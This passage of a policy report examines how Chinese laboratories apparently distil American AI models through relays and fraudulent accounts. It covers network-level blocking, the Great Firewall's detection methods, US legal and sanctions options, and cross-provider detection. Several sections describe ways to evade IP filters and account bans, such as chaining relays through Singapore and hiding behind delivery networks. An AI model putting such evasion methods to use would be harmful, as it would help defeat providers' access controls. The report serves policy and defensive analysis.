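Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. An autonomous system announces its blocks of addresses to its neighbours. Each neighbour adds itself to the path and passes the announcement on to other networks. When several paths lead to the same block, each network chooses one, usually based on cost and distance.

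A small hosting company normally pays a larger network to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet, a service called transit. Two networks of similar size may instead agree to exchange their own customers' traffic for free, which is called peering. Each operator, rather than a central authority, decides which route announcements to accept, so if one refuses a block of addresses, the others can still use it.

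An operator can cut off a single address by null-routing it, which means setting its routers to discard everything sent there. Refusing a route announcement cuts off more, because networks generally ignore announcements of fewer than 256 addresses. An operator that blocks one relay this way usually cuts off at least 255 other addresses too.

A routing mistake can disrupt traffic far beyond the operator that makes it. In 2008, Pakistan's government ordered carriers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom announced a small range of YouTube's addresses as its own so that it could discard the traffic, but the announcement leaked to other countries. Routers prefer the smaller of two overlapping ranges, so much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan, and the site was largely unreachable for about two hours. Many networks now check signed records of who may announce each range. Those checks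 wouldn't detect a relay, because its host announces its own addresses.

Disconnecting a network can work very well when the target has no alternative. In November 2008, two large American carriers stopped carrying traffic for McColo, a Californian host whose servers controlled many of the world's spam-sending computers. Global spam fell by more than half almost overnight and took months to recover.

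Some current hosts look similarly exposed. Recorded Future examined one network, Global-Data System IT Corporation, that sent all eleven of its address blocks through aurologic, so aurologic could have taken it offline until the company found new transit. But new transit can be easy to find. When the British company DataCamp ended its contract with Aeza, a Russian host, Aeza moved to aurologic. After the United States sanctioned Aeza in July 2025, Aeza began moving addresses within 24 hours to a Serbian company that was only a few hours old.

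Relays are also much less concentrated than the spam servers at McColo were. When Team Cymru counted the relays, they were already spread over hundreds of networks. Many of their hosts have plenty of legitimate customers, and disconnecting such a host would harm those customers far more than it would harm the relay.

### A relay in Virginia

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai uses a relay on a rented server in Virginia. The laboratory sends its requests across the Pacific to the relay, which then sends new requests to the AI provider over a route entirely within the United States.

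| Filter | Shanghai to relay | Relay to provider | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI provider's network refuses all routes from China | Works | Works | Direct connections from China |
| The relay's host refuses all routes from China | Stops | Works | All its customers' traffic with China |
| The host discards traffic from China to the relay's address | Stops | Works | Any other Chinese traffic to that address |
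| The host discards all traffic to the relay's address | Stops | Stops | Everything at that address |

The AI provider's filter has no effect on the relay because the relay's requests arrive on an American route.

In the third case, filtering the traffic that crosses the Pacific stops the laboratory's prompts from reaching the relay, though the relay can still contact the AI provider. The filter affects nothing else on the host's network. To install it, the host has to know the relay's address and have either a contract that lets it act or a legal order. A carrier elsewhere on the route could install the same filter, but the traffic might then take another path. The host can filter more reliably because all the relay's traffic has to enter its network.

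The laboratory could get around the third filter by relaying its requests through a server in Singapore, which might cost a few dollars a month. The traffic would then reach Virginia from a Singapore address. The host could respond by discarding everything sent to the relay, but the operator could move the relay elsewhere.

Another obstacle is that Chinese customers may connect to an address that isn't the relay's own. Markovic reports that one of the relay software's commercial sponsors runs a content delivery network built for relays. A content delivery network is a set of servers that receive traffic on behalf of other people's servers. Blocking this network's address could affect all the relays behind it, but blocking an ordinary delivery network's addresses could also affect thousands of unrelated websites.

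### Ending interconnection

The broadest measure would be to stop exchanging traffic with Chinese carriers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, has asked for comments on a version of this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority for Covered List* (2026) explains that US carriers would need the FCC's approval to interconnect with companies on a list of national-security risks, which includes several Chinese carriers. The proposal could also cover data centres and other facilities that those companies own.

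The proposal might not apply to much internet traffic. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, says it seems to focus on traditional agreements between telephone carriers and doesn't specifically mention direct connections between internet networks, although the final rules could include them. Two later FCC votes were narrower, and neither cuts an internet route. In October, the commission ordered international carriers to disclose more about their owners, cross-border facilities and suppliers, according to *Unpacking The FCC's International Section 214 Overhaul* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. In November, it barred China's three main carriers from direct access to US phone numbers (Mack, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, 2026).

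A broad ban on interconnection with Chinese carriers would affect a lot of ordinary traffic. Broadband Breakfast's *Trade Groups Don’t Want Broad Interconnection Ban for Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that China Telecom's American subsidiary connects more than 30 US internet providers to China and nearby countries, even though the FCC revoked its telecommunications licence in 2021. According to Qi's *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections* (2026), China Unicom told the FCC that Chinese carriers are the main gateways for traffic between the US and China. CTIA, which represents American wireless companies, warned that a broad ban on indirect connections could end up "effectively walling us off from parts of the world".

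These companies have an interest in opposing the ban, but they describe accurately how traffic would respond. INCOMPAS, another trade group, pointed out that a ban on direct connections wouldn't reduce demand for communication with China. If the ban covered only direct connections, traffic could pass through a carrier in Japan or Singapore. If it also covered indirect connections, American carriers would have to find out which of their foreign partners connect to China, and nearly every large carrier does.

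The detour would affect distillation less than most other uses. If the longer route adds a tenth of a second to each request, and the model takes 20 seconds to answer, the distiller's collection slows by half a per cent. The distiller can make up for this by sending slightly more requests at once, but a business on a video call to Shanghai can't offset the delay in that way.

### What a national filter achieves

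China's censorship system, the Great Firewall, is probably the best evidence of what a determined government can do with these tools. A few state-owned carriers run almost all of China's international connections, and the government can order them, without court approval, to inspect and block traffic. The government has also been improving the system for more than two decades.

Since late 2021, the firewall has been able to block some disguised traffic that it can't read. Programs such as Shadowsocks encrypt a connection from the first byte, which leaves no recognisable protocol. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (Wu, Sippe and colleagues, USENIX Security 2023) describes how the firewall responds. It examines the first packet of data and can block the connection unless the packet passes one of two kinds of test. The packet passes if it looks ordinary,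 such as readable text or the opening of a normal web connection. It also passes if its average byte has clearly more or fewer than four of its eight bits set to 1, since well-encrypted data has close to four.

Wu and colleagues applied the rules they had inferred to traffic at an American university and found that the rules would wrongly block about 0.6 per cent of normal connections. At that rate, a carrier with 10 million connections a day would block 60,000 of them. China reduced the damage by applying the rules only to certain foreign address ranges, mainly those of popular hosting companies, and to only about 26 per cent of the connections to them.

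A 26 per cent chance of being blocked is enough to make a proxy very frustrating to use. If each connection has the same independent chance, someone who opens ten has a 95 per cent chance of triggering a block (1 − 0.74¹⁰). The firewall then stops that person from reaching the same port on the server for three minutes. An ordinary website that matches the rules once will seem briefly unavailable.

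Later findings suggest that the firewall has limits even with these resources. Zohaib and colleagues reported in 2025 that it had begun decrypting the start of connections that use QUIC, a newer web protocol, to read the name of the site. It blocked fewer connections at busy times of day, apparently because the decryption took too much computing power. They also found that an attacker could make it block traffic between China and unrelated foreign servers. In August 2025, the firewall disrupted all connections on the standard port for encrypted web traffic for about 74 minutes, for reasons that remain unclear.

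The firewall is very effective against casual use. Most people in China don't regularly use blocked foreign sites, at least partly because getting through the firewall is a nuisance and Chinese alternatives are good. The firewall is much less effective against people who need foreign services for work and will pay for a way through. The mainland customers Team Cymru saw connecting to American relays all had to cross the firewall.

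The relays didn't necessarily defeat the firewall, though. They use normal encrypted web connections, which the rules for disguised traffic let through, and the firewall may never have been set to block them. The traffic shows that relays are reachable from China, but not how well they would survive a serious attempt to block them. An American filter would be less likely to succeed, because US carriers have far more international connections and no single authority can order them all to inspect traffic.

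### Could Beijing close the relays?

Beijing could make relays much harder to use. It could find their servers by scanning for relay software, as Team Cymru did, then add the servers' domain names and IP addresses to the firewall's blocklist. It could also order WeChat and Alipay to stop handling relay payments and Taobao to remove relay listings. In February 2023, Nikkei Asia reported a similar order, in which Chinese regulators told Tencent, which owns WeChat, and Ant Group, which runs Alipay, not to offer access to ChatGPT on their platforms.

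The Chinese government has reason to close the relays. Its security ministry worries about the data they keep, and every prompt a Chinese programmer sends to Claude also goes to an American company. But relays give Chinese programmers better tools than they could otherwise get, and may give Chinese laboratories training data. Closing them would upset many Chinese users, mainly to enforce an American company's terms.

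That may be enough to explain Beijing's inaction, which is consistent with tacit support for distillation but also with the government having more important things to censor. Blocking the largest relays would be an easy way for Chinese officials to show they meant what they said in Chengdu about acting on intellectual property theft, and American researchers could check the result by watching for connections from China.

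A crackdown on the public relays would hurt programmers and small companies most. Large laboratories could still use foreign subsidiaries, and Chinese companies can lease private international lines from the state carriers for approved business purposes. If Beijing wanted to look cooperative without stopping distillation, it could close the relays and leave those routes open.

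## Legal powers and legal limits

An American provider can refuse a customer in Shanghai without special legal authority, because a business can generally choose whom it serves. Recovering money from a distiller requires a lawsuit, and forcing another company to switch off a server usually requires a court order or a sanctions order. Most of the relevant law is American because the providers and nearly all the proposals for punishing distillers are American.

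### Suing for breach of contract

A provider's terms of service let it close a distiller's account and sue for breach of contract. LinkedIn brought such a claim against hiQ Labs, which collected data from people's public profiles. In 2022 a federal court ruled that LinkedIn's terms forbade the automated collection and the fake accounts that hiQ's contractors had used. hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent order to stop.

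But hiQ was an American company that an American court could easily reach. A provider that sues a laboratory in Hangzhou has to prove who controlled accounts registered in other people's names, and then collect any damages in China. It also has to show how much it lost, even though the distiller may have paid for every token. Copyright doesn't help much, because American courts require a human author and providers' terms generally give customers whatever rights exist in the model's answers.

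### When a breach becomes hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking. It covers anyone who deliberately takes information from a computer "without authorization" or who "exceeds authorized access". Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and a victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year can sue.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a Georgia police sergeant hadn't broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when he looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His job gave him access to the database, but not for this purpose. The Court held that the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not people who misuse parts that are open to them. It didn't decide whether a contract can close off part of a computer or whether that takes a technical barrier, such as a password.

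A distiller who opens an account honestly and then trains a model on the answers is in much the same legal position as Van Buren. A laboratory that the provider has barred is in a worse position if it uses a false name or a stolen key to get in.

LinkedIn also accused hiQ of hacking, with less success. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that collecting pages anyone can read without logging in probably isn't access without authorization. That ruling does little to help a distiller, because an API requires an account and a key.

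*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (Ninth Circuit, 2016) bears more directly on network controls. Power collected data from Facebook with its users' permission. Facebook sent a letter telling Power to stop and blocked its IP addresses, and Power switched to new ones. The court held that Power's access was unauthorized after the letter. It added that evading an IP block would not by itself make access unauthorized, because a blocked user may not notice the block or may think it was aimed at someone else at the same address.

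A provider that has identified a laboratory distilling its model should send it a written notice as well as blocking it. The block takes away a network address, and the notice makes it much harder for the laboratory to argue later that it thought it had permission to use the service.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that hacking charges may fit distillation better than trade-secret charges, because distillers use fraudulent credentials. It also says indictments of people in China would probably be hard to enforce. In April, a report by the House committee on China nonetheless recommended referring cases to the Justice Department, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

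### Can an answer be a trade secret?

Federal law defines a trade secret as information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily learn it by proper means. The answer to the water-tank problem doesn't meet this definition, because the provider will sell it to anyone with an account.

Taking a very large number of a model's answers might count as taking a trade secret. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a company let the public look up life-insurance quotes on its website, and a competitor used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that no single quote was secret, but that taking enough of them could amount to taking the secret database behind them. IAPS makes a similar argument about a model's capabilities in aggregate, but concedes that this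 would be a novel reading of the law.

The comparison with Compulife is imperfect because Compulife's quotes came straight from a stored database, so collecting enough of them reproduced part of it. A student model, by contrast, learns to imitate the teacher without receiving any of the teacher's weights. The law also permits reverse engineering (studying a product to learn how it works), although lying to obtain the secret counts as improper means.

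A model's hidden reasoning is a better candidate. The provider actively keeps it from customers, and laboratories have put some effort into extracting it.

### Sanctions and the Entity List

Whether the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 applies depends on the trade-secret question. The Act requires the President to identify foreign people and companies that have knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. The President must impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on each company identified. The government first used the Act on 24 February 2026. IAPS thinks the Act could also apply to relays and aggregators, because it covers anyone who gave significant "financial, material, or technological support" to the theft.

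Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), once the President has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, he can freeze a person's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with them, even if no trade secret is involved. Just Security suggests that an existing order on cyber theft might cover distillation, but favors a new order with milder options. The President could, for example, forbid American cloud companies to rent training computers to a named laboratory. He could also freeze the assets of individual researchers, executives and proxy operators, but not those of the laboratory itself.

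The Commerce Department's Entity List is easier to use. A committee of officials can add a company if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it acts against US security or foreign-policy interests. Anyone supplying the company with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules then needs a licence, which Commerce normally refuses.

A listing targets chips and equipment more than model outputs. Commerce has long treated remote use of software as not being an export, so a listed company can often still buy access to a model if the provider will sell it. Commerce took a broader view in June 2026, when it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of Congress demanded to know the legal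 basis and that a legal-technology company sued. Commerce rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

Listed companies can also create new subsidiaries. Just Security cites findings by the risk-intelligence company Kharon that some Chinese technology companies did so within weeks. The Affiliates Rule would close much of this gap by automatically restricting any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. Commerce suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The two governments have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027, and Commerce has extended the suspension to the same date, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

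National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that a company covered by the rule passes the restriction on to the companies it owns. A Hangzhou company partly owns the Dublin software firm through a Singapore holding company, and each company owns more than half of the next. If Commerce listed the Hangzhou company, the rule would cover the holding company and therefore the Dublin firm. The rule also adds up separate stakes, so listed owners with 30 and 20 per cent would together meet the 50 per cent threshold. It doesn't count control without ownership, and it doesn't cover companies incorporated in the United States.

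### What Congress is considering

The main House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (DAAMTA), would give the government 180 days to identify the foreign companies that have carried out "model extraction attacks" and those that run networks of fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of the attackers, and officials would vote on adding companies to the Entity List. The President could also choose to freeze their assets.

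Under the bill, an attack means extracting a closed model's capabilities without permission in order to build or improve another model. The attacker must also have evaded access controls, used fraudulent credentials, or broken terms that forbid such use. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of the requests, or from how well they match another model's development schedule. Distilling an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-20b wouldn't count.

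Under the bill, a relay that only supplies accounts could be placed on the Entity List and have its assets frozen, but it wouldn't appear on the public list, which covers those who conducted or directed attacks. An American relay operator would fall outside the bill's definition, which covers only foreign entities. The bill explicitly protects services that only help people in China reach the open internet for free expression.

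The timing provisions also look like a drafting mistake. As introduced, the bill requires a vote only on companies that officials identify in the routine reviews after the first assessment. Read literally, this leaves out the companies behind the campaigns already on record, although the President could still freeze their assets.

A Senate bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act, appears to give the President less discretion. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) reports that it would have Commerce impose export controls, and the Treasury impose financial sanctions, on every company the government lists. Two other bills concern defence. One, from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff (2026), would help AI companies work together against distillation. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes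 the other, which would produce voluntary standards.

| Bill | What it would add | Last step on record |
|---|---|---|
| DAAMTA (H.R. 8283) | Public list, Entity List vote, optional asset freezes | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0, 22 April 2026 |
| BLADE Act (S. 5252) | Public list, export controls and financial sanctions | Introduced 5 August; lawmakers circulated its language for the defence bill in November |
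| Remote Access Security Act | Licences for remote use of controlled chips | Passed by the House |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Help for AI companies to work together on defence | Introduced 23 July |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary standards against distillation | Introduced 22 October |

The annual defence bill offered the quickest way to turn any of these bills into law. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to go into it, but neither DAAMTA nor the BLADE Act was among them.

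### Do penalties change the calculation?

IAPS argues that detection without credible enforcement is unlikely to change a distiller's incentives. Sceptics reply that sanctions have little effect on a Chinese company that does little business in the United States. Events in the autumn of 2026 are some evidence against both claims.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a flagship model with roughly three trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, which had also slowed Moonshot. No American penalty aimed specifically at distillation was holding these companies back, so detection seems to have slowed them even without such a penalty.

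The evidence comes from unnamed people, and a company that is late with a model may use American restrictions as an excuse. Still, the evidence is consistent with cutting off most of the useful answers having more effect than closing accounts, which a relay can replace within hours. IAPS is probably right that closing accounts changes very little but too pessimistic about cutting off answers.

Zhipu's record gives the sceptics less support than it seems to. Commerce put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic later caught it collecting Claude's answers. By then Zhipu was already under the penalty, and stopping distillation wouldn't have removed it.

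Deterrence depends on how much distillation increases the risk of a penalty. If q₁ is the chance of a penalty for a company that distils, q₀ is the chance for the same company if it doesn't, and F is the size of the penalty, the deterrent is worth

(q₁ − q₀)·F

Moonshot rents the computers it trains its models on and prefers overseas suppliers. It expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all of those suppliers. If each month of delay cost $10 million, an invented figure, six extra months would cost $60 million. If distilling raised the chance of losing the suppliers from 10 to 40 per cent, the deterrent would add $18 million to the expected cost of distilling, about the list price of the most expensive collection in the earlier cost table.

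The overseas computing rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China, whether or not those companies distil. Some operators that already supply these companies need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and Commerce will decide case by case, according to VOA. Unless Commerce takes distillation into account, q₁ equals q₀ and the rule does not deter distillation. It may encourage distillation by making chips scarcer.

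Exposure varies between companies as well. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, said Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on domestic systems. Alibaba also had American approval to buy 75,000 advanced chips, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Threatening to revoke that approval would once have been useful, but none of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted shipments to China.

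One of the three bills cleared for the defence package would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. This would limit what all Chinese laboratories can train, but it would also leave the United States with fewer chip sales to cut off to punish those that distil.

In June 2026, to avoid friction with Beijing, the administration held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, although an interagency panel had approved the additions, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends this kind of discretion because the President can offer to withhold a penalty in return for better behaviour. The offer works only if Chinese companies expect a penalty when they refuse. After the June decision and two suspensions of the Affiliates Rule, they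 could reasonably expect trade talks to protect them, which is an argument for the BLADE Act's stricter approach.

Penalties are most useful against a company like Moonshot, which needs something the United States can withhold, and against individuals who want to travel or hold dollars, but they would not deter an intelligence service.

### Making hosts and carriers act

DAAMTA penalizes distillers and account sellers. As introduced, its enforcement section doesn't let an official order a host or carrier to block a relay, so a government or provider that wants one blocked has to use other powers.

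A US court can order a relay's operator to stop, and the order also binds anyone who knowingly helps to defy it. A host that only rents out a server may not be bound. Federal courts can sometimes order a bystander to help under the All Writs Act of 1789. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld such an order against the New York Telephone Company, which had refused to help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled.

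Sanctions reach intermediaries more broadly. If the Treasury froze a relay operator's property, American hosts, cloud companies and domain registries would have to stop serving the operator. The Treasury used this power in May 2024 against three Chinese nationals it linked to 911 S5, a residential proxy network. A relay operator might argue that it sells information, which IEEPA partly exempts. TikTok and some of its users made similar arguments in 2020, and federal judges suspended the government's restrictions partly on those grounds.

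The US Commerce Department can also prohibit transactions in communications technology and services from companies tied to foreign adversaries. It used this power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A Chinese-owned proxy seller with American customers would be a plausible target, more so than a relay that serves only customers in China.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The companies would collect each customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The rule would also let Commerce restrict accounts from particular countries or customers. Commerce had not finalized it by mid-2025.

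The proposal applies to services that let customers run software they choose. This includes the rented server in Virginia, but probably not an API for Claude, where customers use software the provider has already set up. The rule would therefore help identify who runs a relay, but would do nothing about the fraudulent accounts the relay uses. An operator could also rent from a host outside the United States.

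The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce require a licence for remote use of controlled equipment when that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The bill is clearly aimed at laboratories that rent chips to train models. Commerce might argue that every request to Claude is also remote use, because Claude runs on advanced chips, but that would stretch the idea a long way.

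### Reading traffic and sharing records

Privacy law treats a provider very differently from the companies that carry its traffic. The table gives the general rules, but consent, court orders and narrower exceptions can change them.

| Action | US federal law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Provider reads prompts sent to its own model | Allowed, because it is a party to the exchange | Allowed if it has a lawful reason and uses no more data than it needs |
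| Carrier reads passing traffic to help an AI provider | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Host gives an AI provider records of who connected to a server | Allowed | Needs a lawful reason, such as preventing fraud |
| Host volunteers the same records to the government | Forbidden | Depends on national law |
| Carrier blocks a relay because it breaks a provider's terms | No federal rule against it | Forbidden for companies that sell internet access |

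US wiretap law lets a carrier monitor traffic when necessary to protect its own service and property, but preventing Anthropic from losing revenue does not meet that condition.

Under the Stored Communications Act, a host can give another company a list of the addresses that connected to a customer's server, but it generally can't give that list to the FBI without a subpoena, a court order or an exception. The law dates from 1986, when Congress worried more about government surveillance than about companies trading records.

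The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created a legal exception that let companies share technical signs of a cyber threat with each other and with the government. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, so distillation that does nothing more than breach such terms might not qualify. Using stolen keys or evading security checks in an organised way would be much more likely to qualify.

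Investigators may also face new constitutional limits. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that police conduct a search when they make Google hand over location data for all the phones near a crime scene. An order for every address that connected to a relay would be similarly broad, covering students and programmers as well as any distiller. But the case concerned people's physical movements, and other courts may not extend the ruling to lists of internet connections.

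The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats an IP address as personal data if whoever holds it has a realistic way of identifying the person. A German host could probably justify sending Anthropic the address of a server used for fraud, but it would have more trouble justifying a copy of all its flow data. Any personal data it sent to the United States would also be subject to separate transfer rules. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Automatically closing the account a freelance programmer works with might well count as such a decision, and she could then ask for a human to review it.

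### When competitors defend themselves together

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, so US antitrust law limits what they can agree on. They can fairly safely tell each other which addresses a fraudulent network uses. According to Just Security, this sharing would probably survive the test courts usually apply, which weighs harm to competition against benefits. The companies' lawyers still have to assess each case, and Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty was limiting what the companies shared.

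An agreement to refuse the same customers is riskier, because it can amount to a boycott. If all three companies banned an aggregator that undercut their prices, the aggregator could argue that they had used distillation as an excuse to remove a cheaper seller. The companies can reduce this risk by sharing the evidence but deciding separately whether to ban a customer.

In 2014, the US antitrust agencies announced that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Just Security calls for a similar statement on sharing information about distillation, followed by legal protection from Congress. In its follow-up memo, IAPS criticised DAAMTA for not addressing the antitrust problem and recommended that the government first study which laws actually impede such sharing.

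### People and companies blocked by mistake

The constitutional right to due process protects people against governments, so a customer can't invoke it against Anthropic. If a provider closes an account by mistake, the customer can use its appeals process and whatever remedies the contract allows, which are usually very limited.

Federal law gives customers some protection by forbidding racial discrimination in contracts, which the Supreme Court has held includes discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic background. A rule based on a customer's location or corporate owner is fairly easy to defend under that law. It is much harder to defend a system that gives extra weight to Chinese names or language settings, particularly when it closes the account of a Chinese student in California.

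A mistake on a government list can do far more damage. Export-control law exempts Commerce from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and consider comments, as Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes when discussing the latest suspension. A company on the Entity List can ask officials to remove it, but usually learns of the listing only when it takes effect.

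Courts sometimes intervene. In 2021, a federal judge suspended Xiaomi's place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies because the evidence was too weak, and the Pentagon then removed the company from the list.

Critics expect similar trouble with DAAMTA. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the bill but proposes changes to protect legitimate research. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two of the main objections, which are that the bill relies on terms of service that differ between companies and can change at any time, and that its public list may rest too heavily on accusations by the AI companies themselves. Proposed remedies are to punish only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence against each listed company.

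The published summaries could contain little detail. DAAMTA bars the government from disclosing a provider's confidential information without permission, and the best evidence is likely to be account records and detection methods that the provider wants to keep secret. A company listed by mistake might therefore learn that its requests looked coordinated but not which requests, so it would struggle to show that they came from an ordinary software project.

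## What providers, clouds, hosts and governments must share

When a distiller spreads its requests over several American models, each provider sees only part of the evidence. According to SecureWorld, the September advisory describes central routing software that connects the accused companies to many models and providers, with routes chosen on price. The companies trying to stop distillation do not have a similar view of all the routes.

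### Who holds which piece

| Party | What it sees | What it could contribute | What it loses by cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Prompts, accounts, the last address on the route | Linked accounts and repeated prompt templates | Sales, and the secrecy of its detection methods |
| Cloud platform | Contracts, invoices and usage for the models it resells | The customer behind a suspicious account | Sales, and the trust of business customers |
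| Aggregator | Each customer's use of several providers' models | A stable code for each customer, so that providers can tell them apart | Commission, and customers who value privacy |
| Hosting company | Who rents a server and which addresses connect to it | Other servers the same person rents | Rent and staff time |
| Network carrier | Addresses, times and volumes | Servers that behave like a known relay | Staff time, with little direct benefit |
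| Payment firm | Who pays whom | One card or wallet behind accounts at several providers | Fees, and complaints about privacy |
| Intelligence agency | Foreign communications and secret sources | The organisation behind a campaign | Sources that a disclosure might expose |

A carrier can link events over time that nobody else can. When Lumen studied the proxy system of a Chinese hacking group, it found that machines the group had profiled with a scanning tool later exchanged traffic through the group's proxy network. Similarly, a carrier might notice that a new relay server has the same Chinese customers as one that closed the day before.

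Payment processors could help providers link accounts paid for with the same card. A processor often stores the full card number and gives the provider only a substitute code. If the codes differ between merchants, two providers can't tell that the same card paid for accounts at both, but a processor that serves both can.

Sharing also lets providers combine weak evidence. With the figures used earlier for Khilar's model, a campaign reaches the investigation threshold of 6 after 14,400 exchanges. If the distiller divides those equally among five providers, each sees 2,880 exchanges and calculates a score of only 2.7. Once the providers know which accounts belong together, they can add the five scores and divide by √5, which gives 6 again. They can do this by exchanging only the scores, without sharing any prompts.

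### From one cluster to joint action

Suppose a provider links 300 accounts that share payment cards, a rented server in Singapore and a prompt template. It could work with the others as follows:

1. It saves the evidence and limits the accounts' use, but waits a few hours before closing them, to avoid warning the operator.
2. It writes a record for each address, card code and template, with the time it was last seen, how strong the evidence is, and when the record expires. STIX, a format that security companies already use to exchange threat data, has fields for most of this.
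3. It sends the records to the other providers and to the clouds and aggregators that resell their models. It also asks the server's host to preserve its records.
4. Each recipient searches its own recent activity and replies with the number of matches, without sending names or prompts.
5. The first provider announces when it will close its accounts. The others decide separately whether their own evidence justifies acting at the same time, which lowers the antitrust risk.
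6. For the next two days, they all look for accounts that suddenly become busy, and share those too.
7. Anyone who finds that an account was honest tells the others, and they delete the record.

Phone numbers and email addresses are personal data, so companies would usually compare scrambled versions, called hashes. An ordinary hash gives a phone number little protection, because a computer can hash all 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers within minutes and find the one that matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents outsiders from doing this. A neutral body could hold the key and do the matching, so that the companies couldn't look up each other's customers either.

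Providers should also label relays and distillers separately in the records. In ChinaTalk, Qian criticises Anthropic for describing proxies as tools that a few laboratories designed to extract its models. If one provider labelled everyone who used the Singapore server a distiller, other providers might close the accounts of ordinary programmers. Even if only 5 per cent of the 300 accounts were honest, 15 customers could lose access to five services because of one company's mistake. Recipients should treat a shared record as a reason to investigate, and close an account only on evidence of their own.

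### How fast the exchange has to be

MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to Anthropic's new model within 24 hours. The change was probably easy. An API request includes the name of the model to use, so the software may have needed only a new setting. SecureWorld reports that the agencies interpreted the speed as a sign that MiniMax watched for new releases and had its infrastructure ready.

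The provider chooses the release date, so it could send its partners fresh records the day before, then look for groups of accounts that switch to the new model together. Many honest developers also try a new model on the first day, so this would help only alongside other evidence.

Household addresses leave even less time. If half the addresses in a distiller's pool are replaced every h hours, the share of a list that is still correct after d hours is

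share still correct = 2^(−d/h)

If half the listed addresses changed hands every 12 hours (an invented figure), 94 per cent of the list would be correct after an hour, but only 25 per cent after a day. After a week, almost every address on the list would belong to someone the provider has no reason to block. Rented servers keep their addresses for longer. If half of them changed address every 30 days, a week-old list would still be 85 per cent correct.

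Companies therefore need software that shares address records automatically, within minutes, and deletes them when they expire. A weekly meeting would be too slow for a live campaign, because at the rate DeepSeek reached in July, it could collect about six million exchanges between meetings. Companies can take longer over the evidence that identifies a laboratory.

### When four of five providers cooperate

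A hypothetical laboratory collects a million programming exchanges a day, 200,000 from each of five providers. Four of the providers share information and cut their leakage to 5 per cent, so the laboratory gets only 40,000 exchanges a day from those four combined. It sends the other 760,000 to the fifth provider, which accepts them.

The effect depends on how useful the fifth provider's answers are. If one of them is worth s of an answer from the other four, the laboratory's daily collection, measured in full-value answers, is

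before = 800,000 + 200,000·s

after = 40,000 + 960,000·s

| Value of the fifth provider's answers (s) | Before | After | Fall | Exchanges needed from the fifth provider to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | None | 960,000 |
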